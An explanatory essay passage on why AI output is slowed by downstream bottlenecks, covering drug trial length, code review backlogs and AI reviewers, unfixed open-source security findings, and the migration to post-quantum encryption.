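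High success rates have not made the trials short or cheap. Researchers have to wait for enough participants to break a bone, so they typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and spend $500 million to $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development, so better prediction has not been enough to attract investment, let alone cut trials to a year.

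The one-year figure is too short even for rentosertib, a fairly quick case. Its patients need 12 weeks of follow-up in Phase 2 and probably 52 in Phase 3, a total of 64 weeks before counting Phase 1, recruitment or any decision by a regulator. But 64 weeks is only about 15% of the 8.3-year median, so if rentosertib took the median time, most of the delay would come from things that people could organise better. Osteoporosis trials need three to five years of follow-up, or 36% to 60% of the median, which leaves less to gain from better organisation.

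Amodei and Teslo disagree less than they seem to in the exchange. Amodei expects AI to discover so many drugs that the approval process won't be able to keep up, and he wants the FDA to move faster. He also cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which took about a year and a half to reach the public. They show how fast development can go when governments treat it as urgent, but vaccine trials also get results quickly during an epidemic because many participants are exposed to the virus within months.

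### How a better drug could shorten its own trial

A reader's reply to Teslo, published by Asimov Press, raises the serious objection that how long a drug must be studied depends on the size of its effect, not just the chance that it has one. If every patient with a chronic disease were healthy a few months after taking a new drug, nobody would need 15 years of studies to see that it worked.

In a trial that compares two equal groups, researchers count events, such as fractures. Let h be the rate of events among treated people divided by the rate among untreated people. A standard formula gives roughly the number of events, d, that researchers need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

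d = 31.4 / (ln h)²

Suppose 10,000 people join an osteoporosis trial, half of them get the drug, and 1% of untreated people have a fracture each year. If the drug prevents 30% of fractures (h = 0.7), researchers need to observe about 247 fractures, which takes 2.9 years at 85 fractures a year. If it prevents 70% (h = 0.3), they need only about 22, which takes four months. The trial would take longer if the drug needed time to strengthen the bones.

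Teslo is therefore right about an AI that makes a modest benefit more certain. Raising the chance of success from 58% to 95% leaves h unchanged, so the trial takes as long as before. If AI instead produces much more powerful drugs, the reader is right. The trials so far don't show that AI can do this, though zasocitinib outperformed an approved drug, which is a modest step in that direction.

A powerful drug would still need testing for safety. If 3,000 patients take it and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that the side effect affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. Reaching that confidence takes just as many patients when the drug works better, and a four-month trial cannot detect harm that begins after two years. Regulators might accept more uncertainty for a drug that cures a fatal disease than for one that healthy people would take for decades.

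### Buying time with money, models and new rules

Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, according to Primack and Rychlewski. Money can reduce some of the waiting by letting a company run trials in parallel. If it tests three independent candidates in Phase 2 at once, and each has a one-in-three chance of passing, there is a 70% chance that at least one passes. The three trials take as long as one but need three times as many patients, and a rare disease may not have enough.

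Money and AI labour can also help with recruitment. Reese thinks machine learning could halve the time it takes to enrol patients. If that saved nine of the 18 months in a mid-stage trial, it would shorten the 8.3-year median by about 9%. With unlimited AI labour, a company could search every medical record it was allowed to see and answer every hospital's questions immediately. It would still need patients to agree to take part and nurses to treat them.

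Simulation might replace some experiments. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (2026) reports that AI companies are simulating trials to raise the success rate of human trials. Failures in late trials are expensive. Novartis lost $30 billion in market value in 2026 when its drug for a rare form of muscular dystrophy missed its goal. A simulation that predicted such failures would save years of work, but companies would still need human trials for the drugs it predicted would succeed.

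Simulations are also limited by how well researchers understand the underlying biology. McCarty notes that nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli*, one of the best-studied bacteria. Teslo adds that AI needs more data from people before it can predict trial results with near certainty. Much of that data comes from early trials, so each improvement in the model also has to wait for results from patients.

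Researchers can shorten trials by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as bone density that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as fractures. In blood cancers, about 92% of FDA approvals rely on short-term surrogates, compared with about half in solid tumours. A 2015 study that Teslo cites found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending, and that each year cut from development raised investment by 7% to 23%. Shorter trials may therefore increase how many drugs are developed as well as how quickly.

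Researchers first have to show that the surrogate predicts the real outcome. Getting regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process more than scientific difficulty. AI could combine and analyse the data quickly if companies agreed to share it. Companies have little reason to pay for validating a surrogate that their competitors can then use for free, so public funding could help.

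Governments can change some rules faster than anyone can validate a surrogate endpoint. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the regulator. In the United States, a company usually has to apply to both the FDA and an ethics board. In informal interviews, industry leaders told Teslo that Australian sites start giving patients the drug about twice as fast. Adopting Australia's approach would mainly speed up Phase 1, which is already the shortest phase. It could still help the later phases indirectly, because researchers would learn sooner which drugs deserve a large trial.

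### Effects that take years to appear

Some results take a long time because the effect being studied is slow. Alzheimer's disease develops over decades, and Shaywitz points out that no amount of computing can speed up its progression to show sooner whether a drug worked. Some side effects also take years to appear.

Trials of drugs for ageing are the extreme case. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate of older people by 10%, and 2% of untreated participants die each year. With h at 0.9, the formula requires about 2,800 deaths. A trial of 10,000 people would need about 15 years to observe them, or somewhat less because death rates rise as participants get older. A trial of 30,000 people would need about five years. Enrolling more people shortens the trial only if the drug lowers the death rate soon after people start taking it. If the drug takes 20 years to reduce deaths, a larger trial will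 not produce a result sooner.

Researchers are also looking for surrogates for ageing. *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a new analysis of rentosertib's Phase 2 trial that used six "ageing clocks", which estimate biological age from proteins. The drug lowered the estimates. Blood samples stored decades ago could help show whether a clock predicts who will die sooner, but not whether a drug that lowers the reading also delays death. Establishing that would require at least one of the long trials that the clocks are meant to replace.

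## Putting AI output into use: review, adoption and repair

Much of what AI produces is held up only by the people who have to act on it, unlike a drug trial, which has to wait for patients' bodies to respond. Someone has to check a code change, repair a reported flaw or install a new version before anyone benefits. When AI produces more, these people have more to do. In METR's tabletop exercise, players spent their days checking their agents' work.

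Suppose a team's reviewers can check 100 code changes a week and its programmers submit 90. If AI doubles the submissions to 180, the backlog grows by 80 changes a week. After ten weeks, 800 changes are waiting, and a new one waits eight weeks for review. The simplest way to find a backlog like this is to count what enters and leaves each step. If more work arrives at a step than leaves it, speeding up the earlier steps only makes the wait longer.

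### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes. The company came close to its goal only in the tenth month. In April 2026 the average active developer proposed 44 changes, up from 21 a month in early 2025.

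To estimate AI's part in this, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to developers whose AI use did not change in the same months. This gives a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and the data can't show whether AI caused it. AI's full effect was probably between 1.5 and 2.1 times, but developers chose when to start using AI, which makes any estimate less certain.

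The company's total number of changes rose 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by adding AI reviewers.

| Share of changes that received | Early in the period | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because there were so many more changes, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Each reviewer commented on about as many changes as before, and the changes they commented on took longer to complete. Before the increase, 90% of them went from first draft to completion within about 63 hours. That figure rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Because reviewers had not become faster, the company kept pace by letting more changes go through without human review.

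The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem with it, so a hidden security flaw, or code that will be hard to modify in two years, would not show up in this figure.

### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers later steps in software development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compares their output about five to seven months after adoption. The table adds up the effects of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work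 alone.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Changes proposed for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The study reports that coding activity, measured in commits, rose 180%, compared with 30% for releases. The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they cannot release software themselves.

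Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by applying the constant-elasticity function to each stage in turn. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human work at the next (r = −3), with a weight of about 0.25 on the human work. If the amount of human work at the next stage stayed the same, even unlimited output from the stage before would raise its output by only about 60% (0.25^(−1/3) ≈ 1.6). The estimate comes from autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Agents increased the number of proposed changes by more than the estimate predicts, probably because they also do some of the later work.

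The two studies are consistent because developers propose a change after writing code but before releasing it. GitHub developers proposed 2.5 times as many changes with AI, not far from the doubling at the software company. He and colleagues did not measure the company's releases or customers' use of its software, so the company could have doubled its changes and reversed few of them while delivering much less than twice as much to customers. Less of the gain may also be lost between code and release at a company than on GitHub, where the study covers only public projects and many developers are active only occasionally.

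In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises moving staff towards the end of the process, where they merge, release and maintain software. That should ease a bottleneck inside the company, but not one among its customers. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed about the same. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may not have time to find and try them. AI labour could improve the apps, but it could not give people more time.

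The studies disagree about how quickly companies benefit from better AI. At the software company, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, and heavier use was associated with further gains. This suggests that each company needs months to adapt. Demirer et al. found that the output of early Claude Code users jumped after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which suggests that better models bring gains almost immediately. He et al. could not test this well because almost everyone at the company got the new models at the same time. They found a clear gain of 44% in newer code but only a small, uncertain gain in code from before 2022. Companies with old software may therefore have to wait longer.

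### When AI approves AI's work

AI review can shorten the queue for human review within months, as it did at the software company. The main danger is that the AI reviewer misses the same faults as the author. Suppose 1,000 changes each contain a serious fault, and a human reviewer and an AI reviewer each catch 60% of the faults. If their mistakes are independent, 160 faults get past both. If the AI catches only faults that the human would also have caught, 400 get through. If AI review replaces human review, 400 get through in either case, and probably more if the same model wrote the code.

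Companies that develop AI are also reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. For developers who run fleets of agents, however, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Human review therefore seems to be least common where a few people oversee a lot of automated work.

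Human approval can catch errors or make someone answerable for the decision. AI can take over more of the checking as it gets better at finding errors, but it can't take over the accountability while the law holds people and companies responsible for what they release. A company can usually choose to skip human review of a routine change to business software, though it may still have to pay if the change harms a customer. Software for aircraft or medical devices may also need a regulator's approval, which a company can't waive to save time.

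To tell which kind of approval is causing a delay, a manager can check how reviewers use their time. At the software company, people approved about half of all changes without writing a comment. Some of these reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but if most barely looked, the company could drop many of these approvals and lose little protection. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and tracking the code that nobody reads.

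### Thousands of reported flaws and 217 recorded fixes

The backlog is longer for security repairs. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use, and keeps a public ledger of its findings. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in the ledger by early November. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the ledger marked 217 as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, the people who look after each project.

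Possible software flaws wait in two queues, first for Anthropic to check them before reporting them, and then for maintainers to fix them. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic said that human checking was its bottleneck. Its staff had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, and at that rate the rest would take almost two more years. The maintainers' queue is slower still. Maintainers made 217 fixes in seven months, and at that rate clearing 4,866 reports would take about 13 years. Their pace has also dropped, with only 15 new fixes since September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings.

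The ledger makes repair look slower than it is across the industry. It leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and The Next Web reported that Oracle had moved from quarterly to monthly patches. These companies can pay staff to repair code they own. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, so money would probably help there too.

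Glasswing's findings are also a small part of the problem. VulnCheck attributes 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, roughly 0.5% of all those published in 2026, which implies around 90,000 in total by early November. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442. If maintainers can tell which flaws attackers are likely to use, they can fix those first and reduce the danger much faster than they reduce the backlog.

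A report that nobody has checked properly makes more work for the maintainer, though AI could check reports, remove duplicates and write a tested repair for each flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service as not being vulnerabilities, so they had to read more than two reports for each real one. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are genuine, so either curl is unusual or the two sides define "vulnerability" differently.

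An AI-written repair can also fix only part of a flaw or break programs that rely on the old behaviour. The maintainer decides whether to accept it, and open-source licences usually disclaim liability, so a company that uses the software often has no contractual right to demand a repair. The company can write its own, but then has to keep it working with each new version. Even a good repair protects only those who install it, and publishing it can reveal the flaw to attackers.

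### Replacing encryption

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them means moving to newer standards that use different mathematics. The companies say the public faces no immediate threat. They have not published their methods.

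Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of national security systems to speed up the same move. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) lists the work involved. An organisation has to find every place where it uses the old algorithms, update the systems that issue and check digital keys, and decide what to do with equipment it cannot update. Two computers can use a new method only if both support it, so an organisation may have to keep the old method running until its partners and suppliers are ready.

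An inventory of the systems that still use old encryption shows what is delaying their replacement. If most of them need only new software, the organisation is short of programmers or testers, and AI can help a great deal by searching the code, replacing the old algorithms and testing the result. If they are devices with the old encryption built in, they have to wait for new hardware and someone to install it. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

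The time needed to move to post-quantum cryptography varies widely. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Google is aiming for 2029, and federal agencies, which previously had until 2035, now have until 2030. Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Their support should help smaller organisations that rent computing from them, but not organisations such as water companies that have old control equipment and little money to replace it.

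AI review is riskier here than for most code, because faulty encryption often appears to work. A program that picks predictable keys will still encrypt and decrypt every message correctly, so it will pass ordinary tests. An AI can also miss an old connection that attackers could use, and the inventory will still look complete. Specialists therefore need to check the most important parts. The law also limits the choice of algorithm. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, and a supplier needs the government's approval to substitute one that an AI recommends.

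Organisations may have to repeat some of this work. Otto reports that other research by Anthropic had weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Anthropic found no practical way to break them but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. The joint statement says the weaknesses announced on 5 December are unrelated. Organisations can prepare by building systems that let them swap algorithms without replacing the equipment. This takes longer now but would make the next change much faster.

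Completing the switch to new encryption will not protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now and could read them later if they learn to break the old encryption. If an agency switches in 2030 and its last messages under the old system must stay secret for ten years, the old encryption must remain unbroken until 2040.
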